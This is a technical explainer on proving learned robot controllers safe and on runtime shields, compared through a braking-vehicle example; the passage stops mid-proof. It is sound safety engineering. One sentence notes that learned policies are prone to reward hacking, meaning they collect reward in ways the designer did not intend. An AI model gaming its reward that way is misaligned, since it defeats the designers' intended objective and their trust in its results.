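# Unbounded-time safety proofs and verified runtime monitors for learned robot controllers

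## Learned robot controllers and the safety monitor around them

A robot controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors and brakes. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, from a model of the machine, but they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The learned controller is usually a neural network, and nobody can predict what it will do in every situation.

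Engineers can use such a network safely without changing it by putting a small checking program between it and the robot. Before the robot runs, they prove mathematically that a set of control choices keeps it safe for any length of time. While the robot runs, the checking program tests each choice the network makes against a formula derived from that proof. If a choice fails, the robot takes a safe action instead, such as braking as hard as it can.

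### How a controller learns, and why learning is unsafe

In a simple example, a vehicle drives on a straight road with a fixed obstacle somewhere ahead. It can accelerate at up to A = 2 m/s² and brake at B = 5 m/s². Its controller reads the position and speed at least once every T = 0.5 s and picks an acceleration, which applies until the next reading. Each round of sensing, choosing and moving is a control cycle.

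The vehicle's stopping distance at speed v is v²/2B, because full braking takes v/B seconds to stop it and its average speed over that time is v/2. At 10 m/s it therefore needs two seconds and 10 m to stop. The example simplifies one in *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), where an unknown disturbance also pushes the vehicle forwards or backwards.

In reinforcement learning, the vehicle's position and speed are called its state, and the acceleration it picks is called an action. After each action, the learning program receives a reward, which is a number from a scoring rule that the engineer wrote. The reward might be positive for quick progress and very negative for a crash. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward.

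To do this, the program has to try things. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a balance between exploration, trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation, using the best actions known so far. The danger during learning comes from exploration. A program that has never hit the obstacle has no data showing that it should not accelerate when it is 8 m away, and the ordinary way to get that data is to crash. A crash is harmless in a simulator but a serious problem on a real vehicle.

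Könighofer and colleagues point out that even after training, when a policy only exploits what it has learned, it may still choose an unsafe action. A heavy penalty for crashes makes them rarer, but the penalty is only one term in the total reward, which learning maximises on average over the states that came up in training. A policy can therefore score very well and still drive into the obstacle from some combination of speed and distance that rarely came up.

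Neural networks make this worse, because reading the network does not reveal where those combinations are. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of learned robot policies. They generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data, can be misled by inputs crafted by an adversary, and are prone to reward hacking, or collecting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend.

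### Why testing alone does not settle it

Testing a finished controller until one can trust it takes an enormous amount of testing when the failures of concern are rare and serious. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated this amount for self-driving cars. If a car has a probability F of a fatal crash in any given mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car does no worse, n must be large enough to reduce that chance to 5%, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

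Ten years later, the smaller of these numbers no longer looks unreachable. The robotaxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence about the safety of those cars on those streets. But the miles come largely from a service that was already carrying passengers, so they could not have justified starting it. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and bases its judgement of readiness on a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to operate. Most robot makers will never have a fleet that large, and retraining produces a new policy, to which the old miles only partly apply.

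A low failure rate also differs in kind from a guarantee. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis must include a disturbance even if its probability is only 5%, since it may well occur over a long drive. Falsification, the deliberate search for failures, is a good way to find bugs, but Manganaris and colleagues note that it gives weaker assurance than verification, because a search that finds no failures does not show that none exist.

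The network itself can sometimes be proved safe, but this gets harder as the network grows. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report severe scaling problems when verifiers are applied directly to large models, and the more basic problem of defining what "correct" means for those models. They recommend concentrating proofs on the parts of the system where correctness has a precise definition. For the running system, they use the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s.

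### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which was designed for factories rather than learning robots. Plant managers were refusing software improvements because a bug in the new version could halt production. Simplex let them install the new version while the plant was running, with a trusted controller ready to take over. In the demonstration, a computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that would otherwise fall over. Audience members could rewrite the control software on the spot and insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

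*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with two hypothetical sorting programs, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. A verified wrapper lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or the program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correctly sorted, even if the fast program is faulty.

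Robots are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a single command is "correct". Sha would allow a command, however odd it looks, if the simple controller could still recover from the resulting state. He finds the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller is supposed to stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller is based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

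When Simplex is applied to a learned controller, an untrusted policy proposes an action, a trusted monitor accepts or rejects it, and a trusted fallback takes over after a rejection. For the vehicle, the policy might propose accelerating at 2 m/s². The monitor checks whether enough road would remain to stop afterwards, and if not, the fallback brakes the vehicle at 5 m/s² instead. Control returns to the policy once the vehicle is safe again. Reinforcement learning researchers call the monitor and fallback together a shield. The policy can be a black box, and engineers can retrain it as often as they like without changing the monitor or fallback.

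Safety now depends entirely on the monitor, which is easy to get wrong. Suppose the monitor allows acceleration whenever the obstacle is farther away than the current stopping distance. At 10 m/s with 15 m of free road, the stopping distance is 10 m, so the monitor allows an acceleration of 2 m/s². Half a second later, the vehicle has covered 5.25 m and is moving at 11 m/s. It now needs 12.1 m to stop but has only 9.75 m. The monitor triggers full braking, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at almost 5 m/s.

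Simplex alone does not protect against this kind of mistake. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the design to deep-learning controllers, notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. The correctness of the safety net is therefore itself critical to safety, as Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*.

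*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes two approaches. One requires extensive verification of the monitor and the fallback before the system runs. The other assumes nothing about the fallback and computes during operation whether it would work from the current state. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues took the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). They proved that their runtime checks keep the system safe even with an unverified fallback, and used neural networks to keep groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The method built on differential dynamic logic takes the first approach. It starts with a proof about the robot's motion and derives the monitor from that proof using a procedure called ModelPlex, so nobody has to devise a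 switching rule without proof that it works.

### Offline and online, bounded and unbounded

Offline work happens before the robot runs, and online work happens in each control cycle. Separately, the resulting guarantees differ in how long they last. A bounded-horizon guarantee covers a fixed stretch of future time, while an unbounded-time guarantee covers any number of control cycles as long as the model's assumptions hold.

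These two distinctions are separate, though people often confuse them because many online checks look only a short way ahead and many offline proofs cover all time. In the vehicle example, an online check that simulates only the next half second is bounded. At 10 m/s with 15 m of road, it finds no collision in that time and accepts the acceleration that makes a later collision unavoidable. If the check also simulates full braking after the first half second until the vehicle stops, it finds that the manoeuvre needs 5.25 + 12.1 = 17.35 m and rejects it. This longer check still runs online, but its guarantee is unbounded because a parked vehicle in front of a fixed obstacle stays safe indefinitely.

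Offline work can also produce either bounded or unbounded results. For a bounded result, an engineer might compute that the vehicle avoids the obstacle for the first ten seconds from every starting state in some range. For an unbounded result, the engineer might prove that every action the monitor accepts leaves the vehicle able to stop, however many control cycles have passed.

### Writing the vehicle down as a hybrid program

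A proof needs a precise model, which is hard to build for a robot because it has to include both software that acts in steps and a machine that moves continuously. Mathematicians call such combinations hybrid systems. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes them with hybrid programs, a small programming language in which a differential equation can be a statement.

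| Notation | Name | Meaning | Example from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | Assignment | Store the value of e in x (`x := *` stores any number) | `a := −B`, brake fully |
| `?Q` | Test | Go on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run | `?(v ≤ 10)`, go on only at 10 m/s or less |
| `α ∪ β` | Choice | Run either α or β | `a := A ∪ a := −B`, accelerate or brake |
| `α; β` | Sequence | Run α, then β | `Ctrl; Plant`, choose, then move |
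| `α*` | Repetition | Run α any number of times, including none | `(Ctrl; Plant)*`, any number of control cycles |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | Differential equation | Let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time during which Q stays true | `p' = v, v' = a & v ≥ 0`, drive without reversing |

With p for the vehicle's position and t for a clock, the two halves of a control cycle look like this:

`Ctrl ≡ (?Room; a := A) ∪ (a := −B)`

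`Plant ≡ t := 0; {p' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ T}`

`Room` stands for the condition under which accelerating is safe, and finding it is a large part of the work. The plant is the physical part of the model. Its constraint `t ≤ T` means the vehicle moves for at most half a second before the controller runs again.

`Ctrl` deliberately leaves open whether the vehicle accelerates or brakes when both are possible. It is a control envelope, a description of all the actions allowed in each state, so a proof about it covers every policy that stays inside the envelope, including one that is only half trained. The proof does not show which allowed action is best. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) observes that reinforcement learning is well suited to making that choice.

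To state properties of hybrid programs, differential dynamic logic (dL for short) adds two operators. The box formula `[α]P` is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from there. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩P` is true if P holds after at least one run. Safety claims use the box. The diamond expresses that the robot is able to get somewhere, which also matters, since a robot that never moves is perfectly safe and useless. The safety claim for a controller has this form:

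`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

The formula means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true after any number of rounds of control and motion, whatever choices occur along the way. For the vehicle, Init requires more free road than the stopping distance v²/2B, and Safe means the vehicle has not reached the obstacle. The star makes the guarantee unbounded in time. The formula also covers moments in the middle of a cycle, because the differential equation may stop at any instant up to T, so every such moment is the end of some run.

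A, B and T are symbols in the formula, so a proof holds for all values that meet its assumptions. If a vehicle has weaker brakes, engineers can change the braking value and keep the same proof. They carry out the proof in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL. No algorithm can decide all such formulas, so Fulton and Platzer describe the work as a mix of manual effort and automation. The main human contribution is often a loop invariant, a condition that remains true after every control cycle.

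### The procedure from model to robot

The first three steps of the method and the fifth run offline, and the last two run online. Training can take place in a simulator or on the robot.

1. Write the control envelope and the plant as a hybrid program.
2. Prove in KeYmaera X that the envelope keeps the robot safe for unbounded time.
3. Use ModelPlex to derive the monitor conditions, formulas of plain arithmetic that a computer can evaluate at runtime.
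4. Train the policy behind the monitor, so that it explores only actions the monitor accepts.
5. Where the network is small enough, check before deployment that its choices satisfy the monitor condition.
6. In each control cycle, check the proposed action before the robot carries it out, and use the fallback if the check fails.
7. After each cycle, compare the measured motion with what the plant model allows. A mismatch means that the proof's assumptions no longer fit the robot.

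## Choosing between a proof made in advance and a safety check computed at runtime

The procedure above constructs the safety proof before the robot runs. Many researchers instead give the robot a model of its own motion and have it calculate, in every control cycle, whether the proposed action is safe. According to *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), these online methods mostly guarantee safety only over a bounded time horizon and sacrifice precision or generality for speed, but they can change the model while the robot is running.

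### What reinforcement learning demands of a safety check

Reinforcement learning seems to favour the offline proof for four reasons, though not all of them are sound. A learner takes millions of steps, its policy keeps changing, it reaches unusual states, and the finished robot has to work for as long as anyone uses it.

For the braking vehicle, the offline proof reduces the runtime check to one comparison. The vehicle may accelerate if the free road is at least `vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B`, the distance it covers by accelerating for one cycle and then braking to a stop. A processor does this comparison in well under a microsecond, so the checks for a million training steps take less than a second in total. A check that takes one second would add 11.6 days to the same training run, and one that takes 16 milliseconds would add 4.4 hours. The difference matters in a simulator, which can run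 much faster than real time, but it hardly matters on a real vehicle with a half-second control cycle, because a 16-millisecond check fits easily into the cycle. This favors fast checks in general rather than offline proofs in particular, since reading a precomputed table is also fast.

A changing policy is a good reason not to verify the network itself, because the result no longer applies once training changes the network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues tried this kind of verification in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They trained more than 250 networks to steer a simulated robot past obstacles and kept the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs for each of them that lead to a collision. Establishing where each network was safe took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours. A proof about an envelope and an online check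 both remain valid when the network changes, because neither depends on it, so a changing policy gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Exploration takes a robot into states that nobody would have thought to test. A proof in dL covers them because it holds in all of the infinitely many states that meet its assumptions, and Bohrer and colleagues point out that online verification cannot provide this coverage. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, argue that such coverage may be unnecessary. A robot visits only a tiny part of its state space, so most of an exhaustive verification concerns states it never reaches. With six dimensions and 100 grid points per dimension, verifying the whole space means checking 10¹² points, compared with about 100 along one path.

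A runtime check examines any state the robot encounters, but it does not necessarily show that a safe action will still exist in the next state. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues warn in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that an agent whose shield looks only a few steps ahead can end up in a state where every available action is risky. An envelope proof rules this out by showing that the fallback works from every state the robot can reach.

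The approaches differ most on length of operation. Training often runs in episodes of fixed length, and Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a check reaching to the end of the episode is enough there. A delivery robot's work has no such fixed end, and small risks add up over time. If each half-second cycle carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the robot will collide about once every six days.

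### Computing reachable sets while the robot runs

The most direct online method computes a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a future time, given its present state, the proposed action and the uncertainty in the model. Suppose that wind and slopes can change the vehicle's acceleration by up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. If the policy commands 2 m/s² at 10 m/s, then half a second later the speed is between 10.75 and 11.25 m/s, and the vehicle has travelled between 5.19 and 5.31 m. The program accepts the action if none of the reachable states up to the time horizon is a collision.

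For a robot that turns, the exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the program computes a simpler, larger shape that contains it. This approximation is conservative, but the shape tends to grow at each step, so the robot rejects more and more safe actions. The computation needed per cycle increases with the length of the horizon and the number of state variables.

Bohrer and colleagues report that reachability analysis is usually more automated than theorem proving and doesn't require anyone to find a loop invariant. But engineers also have to trust the reachability software. They note that in an earlier car controller that used runtime reachability, nobody had verified the checker, and nothing tested whether the car's motion matched the model.

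Some researchers save time by moving part of the computation offline. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes several such methods, including training neural networks to predict the result of a reachability analysis. A network can miss a danger, so these methods need a safeguard, such as a measure of uncertainty that flags doubtful predictions.

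### How a short lookahead leads into a trap

The half-second lookahead described earlier let the vehicle accelerate when it was travelling at 10 m/s with 15 m of free road, although it could not then stop in time. A one-second lookahead would also allow this, because the vehicle would cover only 11 m in that second and the check would find no collision.

One half-second cycle later, 9.75 m remain and the vehicle needs 12.1 m to stop, but the check still does not detect this. It rejects further acceleration, which would cover 12 m in the next second, and approves full braking, which would cover only 8.5 m. After another half second, the vehicle is moving at 8.5 m/s with less than 4.9 m left. The check now detects that even full braking ends in a collision, a full second after the decision that made the collision unavoidable.

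A longer fixed horizon does not solve the problem, because the check is then much too cautious at low speed and still unsafe at high speed. With a three-second lookahead, a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s could accelerate only if it had more than 39 m of free road, although it needs only 17.35 m to accelerate for one cycle and then stop. At 30 m/s, the same lookahead would allow the vehicle to accelerate with 100 m of free road, although it needs 111 m.

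*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing rules for switching to a backup controller as overly conservative, yet still open in principle to safety violations. The paper uses reinforcement learning to search for a better rule. On simulated aircraft, this rule let the untrusted controller fly more of the time than earlier methods did, while still guaranteeing safety.

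### Ending every plan with a safe stop

An online check avoids this problem if every lookahead ends in a safe stop, as in the longer check described earlier, which also simulates full braking. Its guarantee then holds for unbounded time, by induction. Suppose the vehicle currently has a plan that ends in a safe stop. If the new proposal passes the check, the vehicle adopts it as its new plan. If the proposal fails, or the computer does not finish in time, the vehicle continues with the old plan. Either way, it has a safe plan in the next cycle, and so in every cycle after that. More generally, Krasowski and colleagues require the reachable states at the end of the lookahead to lie in a safe terminal set, from which the robot can remain safe.

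Model predictive shielding, as Könighofer and colleagues describe it, checks before each action whether a safe policy could bring the robot from the resulting state into a permanently safe one within k steps. If not, the safe policy takes over. Each cycle requires simulating up to k steps, and the vehicle at 10 m/s would need about five half-second steps of braking after the proposed action.

In each cycle, a predictive safety filter solves an optimisation problem to find a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and brings the robot into the terminal set. It might find a swerve that keeps the robot safe where braking alone would fail, so it can allow more actions. However, solving an optimisation problem takes more computation than running a simulation, and the time it takes is harder to predict.

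Both methods need some offline reasoning, because someone has to show that the terminal set is safe forever. This is obvious for a vehicle parked in front of a fixed obstacle, but an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a parked vehicle is not safe if other vehicles can drive into it. Krasowski and colleagues report that designers therefore often settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not count collisions that others make inevitable.

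For the braking vehicle, the online simulation and the offline formula give exactly the same answer. The proof establishes the formula once, for every speed and all permitted values of A, B and T, whereas the simulation recomputes the answer in each state.

### Online shielding on Markov decision processes

Some robots share their surroundings with others that behave probabilistically. Researchers often model this as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues used one in 2022 to shield a program that learned the two-player game Snake. Each snake moves along corridors and picks a new one at each crossing, and the shield has a model of how likely the opponent is to pick each corridor.

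The shield runs while the snake is moving towards the next crossing. It builds all the states that the two snakes could reach within a chosen number of steps and calculates the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each corridor. It then blocks corridors that are much riskier than the safest one. The safest corridor therefore always stays open, even if all of them are dangerous.

Computing time grows exponentially with the horizon because each further crossing multiplies the number of possible futures. Up to 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest took minutes. In practice, a horizon of 15 steps was enough for the learner to finish training without losing a game to a collision.

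The offline alternative was worse in this case. An earlier group needed about six hours to precompute a shield for a comparable problem with a horizon of only ten steps. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version, *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, add that looking up answers in a huge table can delay the robot.

Unlike a moving vehicle, the game also requires decisions only at crossings, which leaves time to compute. The method has no worst-case limit on computing time, so the robot must be able to wait if the answer is late. A factory robot that spends minutes on each task can wait, but a vehicle travelling at 10 m/s cannot. The guarantee also covers only the chosen number of steps. Könighofer and colleagues limited it deliberately because, in a probabilistic model, the probability of an eventual violation is often one, and model errors accumulate over time.

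### Tables and Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

When the state space is small enough, a computer can work out in advance which states are safe. It divides the states into cells and marks the unsafe ones. It then marks any cell from which every action could lead into a marked cell, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each unmarked cell then has at least one action that keeps the robot in unmarked cells, so the safety guarantee has no time limit. At runtime, the robot only has to look up its current cell.

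The difficulty is the size of the table. With 1,000 distances and 200 speeds, the table for the braking vehicle needs 200,000 cells. If the obstacle is a second vehicle with its own position and speed, the number rises to 40 billion.

A safety check must account for speed as well as position. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) give the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but cannot avoid hitting the wall if moving fast. They build shields that use a record of recent positions to limit speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). A shield needs to remember one position to limit speed, two to limit acceleration and three to limit jerk, and they prove that fewer would not be enough. With 1,000 possible positions, these limits require a thousand, a million and a billion entries respectively. To reduce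 the work, they solve for the speed limit first and discard every history that breaks it.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each state instead of a yes or no. In the vehicle example, this value V is the smallest distance to the obstacle that the vehicle will reach if it brakes as hard as it can. It equals d − v²/2B, where d is the free road ahead, v is the speed, and B is the maximum braking deceleration. At 10 m/s with 15 m of road, V is 5 m. After half a second of acceleration, V is −2.35 m, so even with full braking the vehicle would need 2.35 m beyond the obstacle's position to stop.

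Most robots have no such simple formula. Engineers instead solve a partial differential equation on a grid, assuming the worst possible disturbances, and the number of grid points again grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network to avoid part of this computation. A solver computes exact value functions offline for a set of training surroundings, and the network learns to predict them for surroundings the robot has just observed. Evaluating the network is fast, but according to the dissertation, its predictions do not automatically carry the guarantee of the exact solution.

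### Barrier functions

A control barrier function also assigns a number to each state, but engineers do not have to find the exact value function. They can use any function that meets the conditions Henzinger and colleagues set out. The function must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever it is at least zero, its rate of change must be no lower than −α, where α increases with the function's value and is zero when that value is zero. The value can therefore fall quickly while the robot is far from danger, but it must stop falling by the time it reaches zero.

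The vehicle's V meets these conditions. Its rate of change is −v(1 + a/B), where a is the chosen acceleration. If the designer sets α to V times one per second, then at 10 m/s with V = 5 m the condition is 10(1 + a/5) ≤ 5, so the vehicle must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. In each control cycle, solving a small optimisation problem gives the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. The guarantee holds for unbounded time if the function is valid everywhere and the condition holds at every instant.

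The safety guarantee depends on the condition holding at every instant. If the designer sets α to 3V, the condition at the same speed and distance becomes 10(1 + a/5) ≤ 15, which allows acceleration at 2 m/s². After half a second at that acceleration, V is −2.35 m and the vehicle cannot avoid the obstacle. A controller that checks the condition only twice a second therefore needs an extra margin for the time between checks. The dL model includes this delay, because its plant can run for up to T seconds before the next decision.

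### Checking a learned certificate at runtime

A barrier function is a kind of certificate, a function whose properties prove that a system is safe. Engineers increasingly train neural networks to serve as certificates and must then verify them. Henzinger and colleagues tried this for one satellite approaching another, a system with six state variables. An offline tool took 50 seconds to verify a barrier function with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds to verify one with four layers. It had not finished after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons.

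An alternative is to check the certificate only where the satellite is about to go. In each cycle, a monitor computes a region containing every state the satellite could reach within the lookahead period. If that region includes unsafe states, the monitor tests the barrier conditions along the reachable part of the boundary. The network is piecewise linear, so each test only involves checking linear inequalities. With lookaheads of up to 20 seconds, the monitor averaged less than 16 milliseconds per step in a 100-millisecond control cycle.

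How often the monitor raises a warning depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. For a 16-layer barrier function that the offline verifier had found to be wrong, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when it looked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A faulty certificate can thus be good enough for the next few seconds. The warning must also leave time for the fallback to work. If the braking vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every half second, the monitor has to look three seconds ahead and finish each calculation within half a second. Henzinger and colleagues caution that even then the fallback may come too late if the system is already close to the boundary.

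When chance affects the motion, a certificate may hold only on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that climbs a hill in small steps and sometimes slips back. In the model it slips a quarter of the time, so its expected distance to the target falls with each step. This makes the distance a supermartingale certificate, which proves that the robot will eventually arrive. If the real hill is steeper, the robot may slip more often and the proof may no longer apply, but a single slip is not evidence of this.

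The monitor tests the certificate by placing imaginary bets. It starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets part of it that the certificate's value will be higher than a valid certificate allows on average. It raises an alarm if its money reaches 20 units. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. This limit applies to false alarms and does not bound the chance of an accident.

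Detection is slow when the fault is small. In one test, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened a controller's response by 5%, and their three versions of the monitor detected the change in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. When they weakened it by 20%, all three versions detected it every time, but the fastest typically took 1,349 observations, or about 11 minutes at two observations per second. Such a monitor can be used to find out that a model is wrong, but not to check whether the next action is safe.

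### Dividing the work between offline and online

A slow runtime shield adds less computing time if it runs only where the network has not been proved safe. Corsi and colleagues verified the five networks mentioned earlier for a method that does this, called verification-guided shielding. With the shield always on, each decision took 31 to 40 times as long as with the network alone, although the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. They therefore used a verifier to find the input regions where the network is provably safe, and switched the shield on only in the others. The shield was then active in 29% to 45% of steps, and each decision took 13 to 22 times as long as with the network alone.

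In a second task, navigation without a map, the runtime overhead fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. Formal verification was skipped for this task to save time, so the result has only a probabilistic guarantee. The division into regions is specific to one network and has to be redone after retraining, so the method suits a finished policy much better than one that is still learning.

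Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, split the work between offline and runtime computation in a way that does not depend on the policy. Their robot discovers obstacles as it explores unknown terrain. With 20 possible obstacles, a purely offline method would need a separate shield for each of more than a million combinations. They computed one shield per obstacle offline, which took minutes in total. At runtime, the robot combines the shields for the obstacles it has seen, keeping only the actions that all of them allow and removing any that lead to a dead end.

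Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. The guarantee holds for unbounded time because the robot treats everything beyond its sensor range as unsafe until it finds a new shield that covers its current state.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Work before the robot runs | Work in each control cycle | How long the guarantee lasts |
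|---|---|---|---|
| Proved control envelope | Write a model, find an invariant, prove it | Evaluate an arithmetic formula | Unbounded |
| Online reachable sets | Write a model with its uncertainties | Compute all states up to the horizon | To the horizon, or unbounded with a safe terminal set |
| Model predictive shielding | Choose a fallback and a safe terminal set | Simulate the action, then the fallback | Unbounded |
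| Predictive safety filter | Choose a safe terminal set | Solve an optimisation problem | Unbounded, with the last safe plan as a backup |
| Online shielding on a Markov decision process | Model how others behave | Calculate risks over the next k steps | k steps, as a probability |
| Precomputed table | Search every cell | Look up one entry | Unbounded, if the search ran until nothing changed |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value function | Solve an equation on a grid | Look up a value | Unbounded for a full solution, not automatic for a neural approximation |
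| Control barrier function | Find a function and verify it | Solve a small optimisation problem | Unbounded, if the condition holds at every instant |
| Neural barrier function checked at runtime | Train the function | Verify it over the region ahead | To the horizon |

No method in the table can give a firm guarantee unless the model covers what the real robot can do. Krasowski and colleagues call such a model conformant.

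### When to choose which

Online methods have a clear advantage when conditions change. Suppose a delivery vehicle's braking varies between 3 and 5 m/s² with its load. An offline proof with fixed numbers has to use 3 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 16.7 m at 10 m/s, even when the vehicle is empty and could stop in 10 m. An online check can use a new value as soon as the robot has reliably measured it. Offline proofs can leave such quantities open as parameters, as Feng and colleagues do, but someone has to foresee which ones will vary.

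Runtime checks also spare engineers the search for an invariant, which can take an expert a long time and may fail. When many robots move around each other, or nobody knows the map in advance, precomputing every case may be infeasible. An online check with a safe terminal set is then the best choice, provided that the computer can finish the check in time or the robot has an earlier safe plan to follow. If no safe terminal set exists, the guarantee covers only a finite horizon, which the safety claim should include.

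An offline proof is the better choice when a few equations capture the physics that matters for safety and the check has to be very fast, because the control cycle is short or training runs through millions of simulated steps. If the equations are known but nobody can find an invariant, a table or a Hamilton-Jacobi solution can replace it if there are few state variables.

Almost any of these methods would work for the braking vehicle, because it has only two state variables, a half-second cycle and an obvious way to stop. The offline proof still has an advantage, because the resulting check adds almost nothing to training time.

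## Modelling the robot and proving it safe for unbounded time

The proof that justifies the braking vehicle's one-line check is short enough to follow by hand. It requires the model, a loop invariant, and a guard, which is the condition under which the controller may accelerate. Proofs about larger robots are longer but have the same structure.

### The model of the braking vehicle

Feng and colleagues use this kind of model for a train that must stop before the end of the track the network scheduler has cleared for it. For the vehicle, x is the position (p in the earlier sketch) and e is the stopping limit, a line on the road just short of the obstacle. The vehicle may reach the line but not cross it.

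`Init ≡ A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ x + v²/2B ≤ e`

`Ctrl ≡ (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e); a := A)`

`Plant ≡ t := 0; {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}`

`Safe ≡ x ≤ e`

The claim to prove is `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`. The controller can always choose to brake, because braking has no test before it. The test before `a := A` is the guard, which replaces `Room` in the earlier sketch.

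### Deriving the guard from the worst case

Once the vehicle starts to accelerate, the controller might not run again for T seconds. The worst case is therefore a full cycle of acceleration followed by full braking. During the cycle the vehicle travels vT + AT²/2 and reaches speed v + AT. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + AT)²/(2B). The guard adds these distances to x and checks that the sum does not exceed e.

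At 10 m/s these distances add up to the 17.35 m found earlier. If the vehicle has 18 m of free road, accelerating for one cycle leaves 12.75 m, and the vehicle then needs 12.1 m to stop. If it has 15 m, the guard is false and the vehicle can only brake, which stops it after 10 m with 5 m left.

### Why the guarantee covers any number of cycles

To prove by induction that the vehicle is safe in every cycle, we must show that if it is safe now, it is still safe one cycle later. `Safe` alone is too weak to guarantee this. A vehicle 1 m from the line at 10 m/s satisfies x ≤ e, but even under full braking it travels almost 4.4 m in the next half second.

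Induction needs a stronger condition, and the right one is that the vehicle could still stop in time if it braked now:

`Inv ≡ x + v²/2B ≤ e`

This is the loop invariant. The proof then consists of three smaller claims, which hold under the assumptions that A, B and T are positive and v is not negative:

- `Init → Inv` (the invariant holds at the start)
- `Inv → [Ctrl; Plant] Inv` (it survives one cycle)
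- `Inv → Safe` (it implies safety)

The invariant holds at the start because `Init` includes it. It implies safety because v²/2B is never negative, so x ≤ x + v²/2B ≤ e.

To show that the invariant survives a cycle, the proof has to cover both actions. Under full braking, the vehicle is at x + vt − Bt²/2 after t seconds and its speed is v − Bt. Putting these values into the left side of the invariant gives

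`(x + vt − Bt²/2) + (v − Bt)²/2B = x + v²/2B`

Every term with t cancels, so the left side keeps its old value, which was at most e. Braking therefore shortens the stopping distance by exactly the distance the vehicle travels. For example, in half a second of braking from 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 4.375 m and its stopping distance falls from 10 m to 5.625 m.

Under acceleration, the left side becomes

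`x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/2B`

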